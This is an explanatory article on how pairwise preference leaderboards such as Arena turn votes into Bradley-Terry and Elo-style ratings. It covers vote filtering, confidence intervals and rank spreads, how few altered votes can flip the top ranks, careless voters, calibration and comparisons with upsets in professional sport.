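# How far pairwise preference leaderboards predict AI model behaviour in new settings

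## How votes between AI models become a ranking

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by votes on which of two answers is better. The best known is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two models whose names the site hides, and pick the one they prefer. Arena turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model, using statistical methods similar to those used for chess ratings, and lists the models from highest to lowest.

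The votes record how often users of one website prefer one model's answer to another's on the requests they bring to it. Many readers treat the resulting list as a broader judgement of which model is best. A company choosing a model for legal work needs to know how well it will do that work, and a regulator worried about models that act on their own needs to know how they will behave when they do. Whether the ratings help predict either depends partly on how they are calculated from the votes.

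### From a prompt to a published score

Visitors vote in Arena's Battle Mode, where they enter a prompt and two models answer it side by side. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), follow-up prompts go to the same pair until the visitor votes; the site then reveals both names and draws new models for the next answer. In 2023, voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *chatbot arena compares chatbots side by side*. Users can also choose two models by name in a separate mode, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings.

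Hiding the models' names keeps voters from rewarding a famous brand, but it doesn't make them check the answers. Arena instructs voters in *How It Works* to decide "which answer best fits your needs", and a vote for a fluent but wrong answer counts as much as a vote for a correct one.

Arena also decides which models meet. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and usually gives each public model the same chance of being chosen, with some adjustments. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned extra battles for new models and for the leaders, for example. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names, including several variants at a time, and Arena sends them the results privately. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, typically more, before it gets a public rating.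 If it collected those votes before its release, Arena marks the rating "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

Arena excludes some votes before it calculates the ranking. It caps the number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of submitted votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It then uses a language model to filter out votes on prompts that try to make the competing models reveal their identity, such as "What is your name?" These account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

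In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May 12 the resulting votes have counted towards its ratings. These votes come after earlier conversation and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. They have therefore changed the comparison distribution, which is the mix of prompts, voters and opponents that the votes come from. The ratings now rest on more data, but they also measure something slightly different. Arena found that the new votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. It added a term for each bias to its statistical model so that neither should raise a model's rating.

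### From a Berkeley project to a company

In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published the first leaderboard, which ranked nine chatbots using about 4,700 votes from April 24 to May 1, 2023. Most of the votes were on English prompts. Vicuna-13B, developed by LMSYS, the research collective that also ran the site, came first with 1,169 points, and Stability AI's StableLM came last with 858. By December 2023 LMSYS had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. In September 2024 the leaderboard moved to its own web address to give it more independence (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

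Arena began as what it calls a "PhD research experiment" at UC Berkeley and became a company in spring 2025. The team promised at the time that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", as quoted in Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. Investors put in $100 million that May and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The company started selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories in September 2025, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena (2026) put its annualised revenue at $100 million and its users at more than 10 million a month. It raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena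 Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena now earns money from the kind of company whose models it ranks. Anyone can run *Arena-Rank*, the LMArena code behind every leaderboard on the site, for free. However, Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can test the method but not the full published list.

### The formula

The calculation rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength and makes the chance of winning depend on nothing else. If A has strength a and B has strength b, both positive numbers, then

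P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Each AI model gets a strength score, and a model with twice its opponent's score is expected to win two votes in three. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this method in 1929 to rank chess players in tournaments that some had not finished. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time.

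Raw strengths make awkward reading, because the best competitor can be hundreds of times stronger than the worst. The chess-style scale therefore takes logarithms:

R(A) = 400 × log10(a) + C

Here R(A) is A's rating, and C is any constant that puts the numbers in a familiar range. With ratings in place of strengths, the first formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A competitor with ten times the strength of another is rated 400 points higher and has a 90.9% chance of beating it, or odds of 10 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other ratings.

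Nobody observes the strengths. Arena has to infer them from the votes, and it does so by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. For the plain Bradley-Terry model the solution has a property that anyone can check by hand: each model's predicted number of wins, added up over the opponents it actually met, equals the number it really won. (A model that won every vote would have no finite rating, since a higher one would always fit better.)

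In an invented example, model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, B wins 60 of 100 against model C, and A and C never meet. Odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so A stands about 70 points above B and 141 above C. Multiplying the odds for the two pairs gives 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C in 69% of votes. Because the method can predict results for pairs that have never met, Arena does not need votes on all of the more than 90,000 possible pairs among the 427 models on its text leaderboard.

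Now suppose A also meets C in 100 votes and again wins only 60. No three ratings can reproduce these results, because if A is rated above B and B above C, A should beat C more often than it beats B. The fitted ratings are a compromise, with gaps of 47 points between neighbours. If B's rating is 1,500, A has 1,547 and C has 1,453.

| Pair | Wins in 100 votes (invented) | Wins that the fitted ratings predict |
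|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 56.7 |
| B against C | 60 | 56.7 |
| A against C | 60 | 63.3 |

A's predicted wins add up to 120, equal to its real total, although both individual predictions are off by more than three votes. The models rank A, B, C, as expected. Readers who see only the ratings cannot see these errors.

The compromise also depends on how often each pair of models met. If A and C had met 200 times and A had again won 60%, the gaps between neighbours would be 42 points instead of 47. Models on Arena do not meet equally often, since new ones have had less time to collect votes and retired ones collect none. In July 2025 Arena began to weight battles in inverse proportion to how frequently they appear. Its policy describes the resulting scores as unbiased regardless of how it samples battles. This is right in the limited sense that the weights stop differences in how often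 models meet from moving the ratings, but they cannot make the three ratings in this example match all the results.

The formula has only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023 update) counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties become 60 wins and 40 losses. It is also easy to add terms to the formula. Arena adds them to adjust for how an answer looks, which it calls style control, and for the two biases in converted chats.

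### Updating after each game, or fitting everything at once

People often call Arena's numbers Elo ratings, and until December 2023 they were. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. It shares the 400-point scale with the fitted version but changes the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

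The score is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. The expected score comes from the formula for win chances, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Beating a much weaker opponent barely raises a model's rating, because the expected score was already near 1.

The order of the votes affects the ratings under this rule. Suppose two models both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins one vote against the other. The winner of the first vote rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. The second vote goes to the lower-rated model, so it moves both ratings by about 17.5 points instead of 16. The model that won last finishes about 3 points ahead, even though both have the same record. Fitting both votes together would give the two models equal ratings.

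Elo updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess, because players improve and decline, and clubs around the world can update ratings without a central record of every game. LMSYS argued that neither advantage applies to AI models, because most models do not change after release and the site holds the complete history of votes. Its Elo ratings had varied considerably, so for a while the team shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and computed the ratings for each. Switching to a method that fits all votes at once barely changed the average ratings or the ranking, but it narrowed the uncertainty estimates, which had been too wide.

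The assumption that a model stays the same is safest when its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, because companies that host their own models can alter them without notice. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning 57 votes in 100. At first the team could not tell whether users preferred the older version, whether the site's visitors had changed over the summer, or whether the older version had benefited from never being compared with newer models. It put the March version back online, and the result held after 1,000 new votes, which suggests a real preference, though the sample was small.

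### What a gap is worth

The scale makes small differences look large. A lead that changes the order of the list may be hard to notice in use:

| Lead in rating points | Expected wins in 100 votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 52.9 |
| 50 | 57.1 |
| 100 | 64.0 |
| 200 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 90.9 |

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, listed the leading laboratories' ratings on Arena in March 2026 as 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. At those ratings, the leader would win 51.2 votes in 100 against the second-placed laboratory and about 53 in 100 against the fourth. The ranks alone would be accurate but of little use to a buyer, because they do not show how small these gaps are.

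The top of the list was about as crowded eight months later, on November 22, 2026, when the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes. The words in brackets are the models' effort settings.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Leader's expected wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 | 51.0 |
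| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 | 52.2 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 | 52.2 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 | 52.9 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 | 53.7 |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | Meta | 1,493 | 54.9 |

The difference across the top 15 places amounts to five votes in a hundred. Some of the rankings are odd if one reads the list as a measure of general ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena first listed in February, is one point above Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra has been on the list since September. Further down, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 1,436 points, and Arena puts its price at a hundredth of the leader's. By the formula, it should win 37 votes in 100 against the leader. The gaps eventually become substantial. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, has 1,305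 points and should win 22 in 100 against the leader.

### Four claims inside one number

A reader who sees that Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points may draw any of four conclusions, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that the ranking is reliable, meaning that a fresh set of votes from the same source would again put Carbon ahead. Reliability depends mainly on the number of votes. Arena publishes confidence intervals, which are ranges of plausible ratings, to show how much the ratings could vary by chance.

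A reader may also trust the predicted win rates and expect Carbon to win 51 of 100 votes against Argon and 78 of 100 against Granite. Agreement between predicted and observed win rates is called calibration. The three invented models show how a ranking can look sensible while the percentages are wrong. Zheng and colleagues compared predicted and observed rates in 2023 and found that the ratings predicted "relatively well". However, they had only about 130 votes per pair on average, too few to detect an error of a few percentage points.

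A single rating per model is enough only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The ratings must also predict the size of each advantage, whatever the opponent or prompt. Arena's own results give some reason for caution. Among prompts classed as software and IT, which account for a third of all votes on the text leaderboard, Arena (2026) had Carbon ahead of the runner-up by a single point.

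Buyers and regulators most need to know whether the ranking holds in other settings, such as whether the model people prefer in chat will also write better contracts, state fewer falsehoods, or refrain from deleting files without permission. The degree to which a rating predicts such things is its transfer, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not measure. Arena's *FAQ* says that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes do make it more reliable, but they make it representative only of the people who vote and the prompts they bring. Ten million more votes from the same visitors would not show which model writes better contracts. To gather other evidence, Arena launched a leaderboard in 2026 that adjusts for factual accuracy, and then an Alignment Index that scores models on 90,000 sessions of work as agents (Arena, 2026).

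## Reliability: would the same ranking come out again?

The direct test of Arena's reliability would be to collect nine million new votes from the same source and check whether they gave the same ratings. Nobody will run that experiment, but the variation within the existing votes allows an estimate of the result.

A ranking can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. If every voter simply chose the longer answer, new votes would reproduce the ranking almost exactly, but it would be a ranking of length. Two repeatable rankings of the same models can also disagree, depending on how the answers are generated. Language models pick their words partly at random, and normally each model in a comparison draws its own random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the models shared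 the same random numbers, the ranking of three or more models could be different, even with unlimited comparisons. Each model would give the same mix of answers as before, but its good and bad answers would be paired differently with those of the other models.

### How many votes a gap needs

The simplest case is two models that meet each other directly. If A wins a share p of n votes, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the observed share tends to lie from the share that endless voting would settle on. Between closely matched models, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points, so on the rating scale

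standard error of the gap ≈ 347 / √n

The standard error of the estimated Elo rating gap between two evenly matched models is about 35 points after 100 votes between them and 3.5 points after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time.

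Now let A be 10 points better than B. A should win 51.44% of votes, which is 1.44 percentage points more than an equal model would. For a lead of that size to reach 1.96 standard errors,

0.0144 = 1.96 × 0.5 / √n

and n comes to roughly 4,600 votes, not counting ties. Even this is optimistic, because luck makes the observed lead smaller than the true one about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Arena would need about 9,500 votes.

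| True gap in points | Decisive votes for the expected lead to reach the 95% level | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464,000 | 947,000 |
| 5 | 18,500 | 37,900 |
| 7 | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 1,160 | 2,370 |
| 50 | 180 | 380 |

The top two models were seven points apart in November 2026. Few pairs on Arena can have met often enough to measure so small a gap reliably, since its 9.2 million votes average about 100 for each of the roughly 91,000 possible pairs. The ratings therefore depend mostly on opponents that two models have in common, which is less efficient than comparing the models directly. If A and B never meet but both face the same well-measured opponents of similar strength, the estimated gap between them includes the errors in both ratings. Each model then needs about 9,300 votes before a 10-point gap is significant at the 95%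 level.

### Intervals for ratings and for ranks

The bootstrap is a general method for estimating the errors in the ratings when one calculation covers hundreds of models. The analyst draws recorded votes at random, replacing each one after it is drawn, until the new set is as large as the original. Some votes appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the ratings to the new set and repeats the process hundreds of times. A model's interval is the range containing the middle 95% of its ratings. Arena's current code uses a formula that gives nearly the same result faster.

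Leaderboards rarely score the same model twice. In one case, disputed in 2025, critics objected that identical copies of a model had received different scores on Arena. Arena replied that the scores, 1,069 and 1,054, had margins of error of about 27 and 20 points, so their intervals overlapped. The reply holds up, because with margins that wide, two identical models would end up at least 15 points apart nearly four times in ten. For the same reason, a 15-point lead based on so few votes is weak evidence that one model is better.

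An interval for a rating does not directly give an interval for a rank, since a model's place depends on its rivals' errors as well as its own. In November 2025 LMArena therefore introduced a second figure, the rank spread. Arena works out a model's best possible place by counting only the rivals whose entire intervals lie above its own. The worst possible place also counts every rival whose interval overlaps with the model's. One snapshot of the leaderboard from Arena began like this:

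| Place | Developer | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |

The model in first place has the fewest votes and the widest interval of the six. Judging by these figures alone, there is about a three in four chance that it is really better than the model in second place. The model in sixth place has twenty times as many votes, and its rating is known to within 3 points, but its rank is still uncertain by eight places because so many other models have nearly the same rating.

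The overlap rule is stricter than necessary for a single pair of models. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 2.8 standard errors, whereas the usual test requires 1.96. But the rule may not be strict enough for ranks. A rank depends on dozens of pairs, and each additional pair increases the chance of finding a false difference. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, correct for this. They test each model against every rival, require stronger evidence to allow for the number of tests, and count how many rivals are clearly better and how many are clearly worse.

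They applied the method to 45 models, using 140,000 votes that Arena had released. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, 44 points ahead. The next seven models were hard to separate. Six could have been second, and none could have been lower than eighth. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in 12th place, could have been anywhere from 9th to 20th. These intervals matched Arena's rank spreads for about half of the models and were mostly wider for the rest, so Arena's spreads are reasonable but slightly too narrow where scores are close.

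The bootstrap can understate uncertainty about ranks. If two models are exactly equal, luck will put one ahead in the recorded votes, and every resample starts from that lead. In simulations with tied models, Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, rather than the intended 90% or more. Intervals from their own method contained them 98% of the time. This is a practical problem because near-ties are common at the top of AI leaderboards.

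### Chess ratings with a margin attached

The plain Elo system gives new and experienced players alike a single rating, with no measure of its uncertainty. In the 1990s the statistician Mark Glickman devised Glicko, a system that adds a rating deviation, which is the standard error of the rating. A new player starts at 1,500 with a deviation of 350, so the 95% interval runs from about 800 to 2,200. The deviation shrinks as the player completes games.

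The deviation also determines how far a result moves the rating. If a new player beats an established opponent who has a rating of 1,500 and a deviation of 50, the newcomer's rating rises by 175 points and their deviation falls to 248. If a player with the same starting rating as the newcomer but a deviation of 50 wins the same game, their rating rises by only 7 points. Results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain count for less.

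Inactivity makes the deviation grow again, up to the starting value of 350:

new deviation = √(old deviation² + c² × idle periods)

The constant c reflects how quickly players' strength tends to change. With c² = 1,200, for example, ten idle periods raise a deviation from 50 to 120. This adjustment is relevant to leaderboards even though AI models do not lose skill when idle, because hosted models and Arena's comparison distribution can both change. An old rating may therefore reflect conditions that have since changed somewhat, and a method that fits all votes at once does not widen the interval to allow for this.

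Glickman's approach is most useful for newly listed models. In Glicko's terms, the 1,000 votes that Arena requires for a listing would reduce a model's deviation from 350 to 11 if its opponents were well measured and of similar strength, giving a 95% interval of about 22 points either way. A new model that entered the November 2026 list at 1,512, level with third place, would have an interval from 1,490 to 1,534. That range covers the ratings of all the top 15 models, so the new model's true place could be almost anywhere among them. In another ranking, Arena put a Google model first at 1,564 ± 25, based on 605 votes. The third-place model was 39 points behind and could still have been the best.

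New models with few votes are also more likely to take first place by luck, because their ratings have larger errors in both directions. One remedy is to rank models by a cautious estimate of their skill. LLM Stats, another site that ranks models by votes, uses TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed for online games, and publishes each model's estimated skill minus three standard deviations. Under the same rule, the leader in the Arena snapshot above would drop to about 1,511 and the runner-up to 1,514, so they would swap places. The rule makes lucky first places less likely, but it also underrates good new models until they have enough votes.

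### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model on a leaderboard, if they could choose which ones. Trying every combination is impossible, so the researchers took two models near the top and estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. They then deleted the votes that contributed most to the leader's advantage, refitted the ratings exactly and checked whether the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, although the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the order.

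In an old release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, two versions of GPT-4 led the list. Deleting two votes, about 0.003% of the total, made them swap places. Both votes recorded a GPT-4 version losing to a much weaker model. One voter had asked how to write an installable Python package and preferred Vicuna-13B's answer, even though it ended abruptly. Surprising results like this have the most influence on the ratings. If the rating formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls on its rating 19 times as hard as a win does.

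The team ran the same check on other leaderboards and, for comparison, on basketball and tennis results:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
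| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-Bench had the most stable ranking of the AI leaderboards. Huang and colleagues think this is because it has 80 carefully designed questions and most of its human judges were graduate students. But it also has only six models, and its top model may simply have had a larger lead.

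Deleting the most damaging votes is very different from ordinary sampling error, because those deletions all push the ranking in the same direction. Random deletions remove votes for and against the leader in roughly equal measure, so their effects mostly cancel out. When the team deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and on every other dataset it stayed the same in all 100.

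The share of votes that must be deleted to reverse a ranking depends on the size of the gap between two models, and does not show whether that gap is real. Suppose A leads B by 10 points and has won 514 of their 1,000 votes. Deleting 29 of A's wins, or 2.9% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes and the same 10-point gap, the share is still 2.9%. But the lead in the smaller sample is less than one standard error and could easily be luck, while the lead in the larger one is 29 standard errors and practically certain to be real. On a full leaderboard the share is even smaller, because most votes involve neither of the two models.

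The evidence fits this explanation. The NBA ranking involves no careless voters, but it was almost as easy to overturn as Chatbot Arena's. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed GPT-4 version, leaving the leader's nearest rival further behind, they had to delete 38 votes instead of two to overturn the ranking. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63.

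Someone choosing a model has little reason to worry about the two votes, because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied and picking the "wrong" one would have made almost no difference. The result matters more to people who rely on the exact order, such as a company that advertises its first place or a buyer that always licenses the top-ranked model. Close ranks are also the easiest to change with planted votes, which is a reason for Arena to screen out abnormal voting patterns.

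Confidence intervals do not remove this sensitivity. The researchers also tried Arena's older ranking rule, which let models with overlapping intervals share a place, and 29 deletions were enough to change which models shared first place. The intervals also assume that votes are independent, although the same person may cast many of them.

### Deleting, adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the method to adding or reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, its search changed the top-ranked model by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. Reversing a vote has the largest effect because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

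Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions, and on WebDev Arena the two teams' counts were further apart, at 18 and 179. Both teams used approximate searches, so each count is only an upper limit on the smallest number of deletions that would work, and the lower count is the closer estimate. These differences are a reason not to compare leaderboards too finely on this measure.

The 2026 study also set a stricter test, in which two neighbouring models must swap places and end up with intervals that no longer overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on the Chatbot Arena data, the number of deletions needed rose from two to 19, still only 0.03% of the votes.

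The order as a whole was much more stable than any single model's rank. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured the order's stability with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models keep their order. Thirty reversals, chosen to do the most damage, lowered τ from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

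Removing a whole model changed the ranking more than removing two particular votes. When the team deleted every vote involving the most influential model, 6.2% of the total, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places, and the set of models in the top ten changed. This is also a more realistic threat to reliability, because Arena regularly retires models. A retired model's old votes can stay in the calculation, but it is no longer a common opponent for new models.

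### Careless voters

Some voters do not read the answers. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model this by giving each voter a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q the voter judges as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and otherwise the voter tosses a coin:

P(voter prefers A) = q × a / (a + b) + (1 − q) / 2

If one vote in ten is random, a 10-point gap shrinks to about 9 points, and the number of votes needed to detect it rises from 4,600 to 5,700. If half of all votes are random, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the number rises to 18,500. Random voting makes every gap look smaller and harder to detect, but with enough votes it does not change which model is ahead. More votes will not, however, average away the preferences of groups of voters with consistently different tastes.

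Aczel and colleagues estimated each voter's quality from how well their votes agreed with everyone else's, and gave unreliable voters less weight. To test repeatability, they resampled whole voters instead of single votes, which keeps each person's votes together. The benefit was large in a comparison of image-compression systems. Among people who had not passed checks of their eyesight and screens, the standard method picked the right winner in 24% of resamples and the new method in 61%. Among those who had passed, both methods were right in about 99% of resamples or more. The methods hardly differed on a set of more than 100,000 comparisons of chatbot conversations, where the standard method was right in 97% of resamples and the new one in 98.5%. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of rating and that paid for the image study, but the chatbot results give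 little support to its product.

Careless voting can still move models several places up or down a crowded list. Huang and colleagues report that when Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, two models moved by as many as five places. A move of that size can reflect a small difference in score. In Neuhof and Benjamini's ranking of 45 models, fewer than five points separated 12th place from 17th.

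## Calibration and upsets: do predicted win chances match results?

Even if nine million new votes reproduced Arena's ratings to within a point, the win rates calculated from those ratings could still be wrong. In November 2026, the formula that converts ratings into win rates gave Gemini 4 Carbon a 78% chance of beating IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. If voters preferred Carbon only 70% of the time, it would still rank far above Granite, but anyone using the 78% figure to decide whether Carbon was worth paying for would overestimate its advantage.

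If the ratings are well calibrated, favourites win about 70% of the votes in which the formula gives them a 70% chance. To make a calibration plot, the analyst sorts votes into bins by the favourite's predicted chance, then plots the share that favourites won in each bin against the average prediction. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it mean that favourites win less often than predicted.

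Measuring the favourites' share of wins in a bin to within 2 percentage points at the 95% level takes about 2,400 votes. Few pairs of models on Arena have been compared that often, so each bin has to combine votes from many pairs, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Scoring a forecast

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the left-hand answer a 50% chance in every vote is perfectly calibrated as long as left-hand answers win half the time, and has no idea which model is better. Statisticians therefore also use scores that reward forecasts for separating likely winners from likely losers. If p is the forecast chance that A wins, and o is 1 when A wins and 0 when it loses, the two most common are

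Brier score = (p − o)²

log loss = −[o × ln(p) + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

The analyst averages either score over all votes, and lower is better. Log loss is much harsher on confident mistakes:

| Forecast for A | Brier, A wins | Brier, A loses | Log loss, A wins | Log loss, A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 99% | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

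If A's true chance is q, the expected Brier score works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The left-hand term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the right-hand term is the penalty for getting the chance wrong. For two models with a true 53–47 split, the luck term is 0.2491, so a perfect forecast scores only 0.0009 better than a 50–50 forecast, which scores 0.25. This is why competing rating methods often differ only in the third or fourth decimal place.

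### How many upsets to expect

An upset is a win by the lower-rated competitor. If the formula is right, the chance of an upset in any one vote is simply the weaker side's win chance, so over many votes

expected upset frequency = average of the weaker side's win chances

If two models are 22 points apart, the lower-rated one's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(22/400)), or 46.8%, so it should win about 47 of every 100 decisive votes. Upsets this frequent are consistent with accurate ratings. An upset rate of 30% would indicate a problem with the ratings, because it would mean that the true gap was much larger than 22 points.

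The expected frequency of upsets also depends on how often each pair of models is compared. Carbon should lose 49% of votes against Gemini 4 Argon and 22% against Granite. With the same ratings, the expected upset rate is 35% if the votes are split equally between the two opponents and 46% if nine in ten are against Argon. An observed upset rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate that the ratings imply for the same mix of pairings.

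In some kinds of work, even the best and worst models are closely matched. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 votes from 678 people in advertising and marketing, who compared ideas from 16 models. In the fitted ratings, the best model beats the worst only about 61% of the time, so every pairing should produce upsets in at least about 39% of decisive votes. The researchers, who work for Springboards.ai, reasonably advise buyers to give more weight to factors such as cost and speed.

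Counting upsets in the same votes that produced the ratings is a weak test, because the fitting method makes each model's predicted wins match its real total. If the favourite's surplus of wins over the prediction in each pair is multiplied by the rating gap, the sum across all pairs is therefore always zero. In the invented example of models A, B and C, the favourites won 3.3 more votes than predicted in each of the two pairs with 47-point gaps, and 3.3 fewer in the pair with a 94-point gap. Weighted by the gaps, these errors cancel out, as they would have however people had voted. Individual pairs can still look wrong in the fitted votes, but a general tendency for favourites to win less often than predicted will only show up in new votes.

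### Upsets in professional sport

Upsets happen in sports at rates that would alarm many readers of AI leaderboards. In *What is the most competitive sport?*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner counted how often the team with the worse record on the day of the game won. They left out games where the teams had equal records or no record yet.

| Sport | Upset frequency | Constant rating gap that would give the same frequency |
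|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 45.2% | 33 points |
| Baseball | 44.1% | 41 points |
| Basketball | 36.5% | 96 points |
| American football | 36.4% | 97 points |

On this measure, a vote between the first and fifteenth models on Arena's November list, which are 34 points apart, is about as hard to predict as a soccer match. A team's record is a crude rating, especially early in a season, and it doesn't account for the strength of the team's opponents. But adjusting for schedule strength changed the upset frequency by less than 0.007 on average, according to *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*.

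Frequent upsets make it harder to identify the best team when there are few games. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates the chance that the strongest team finishes the regular season with the best record. The chance is 31% in Major League Baseball, where teams play 162 games and the upset probability is 0.44, and 30% in the National Football League (NFL), with 16 games and an upset probability of 0.37. In basketball it is 45%. The calculation simplifies by using one upset probability for each whole league, although a team near the bottom is less likely to beat the champions than to beat its neighbour in the table. Arena can overcome the same randomness by collecting tens of thousands of votes per model, far more than the number of games a baseball team could play in a season.

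Unpredictable games can still have well-calibrated forecasts. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) tested this in *How often does the best team win?*, using betting odds for four North American leagues from 2006 to 2016. Their data covered 26,728 baseball games, 13,290 basketball games, 13,020 hockey games and 2,560 football games, with odds for more than 99% of them.

Bookmakers' odds need a correction before they can be read as probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a bet on the Chicago Cubs would break even if they won 55.9% of the time, and a bet on the Arizona Diamondbacks would break even at 46.1%. These add up to 102%, and the extra 2% is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing both by 1.02 gives win chances of 54.8% and 45.2%.

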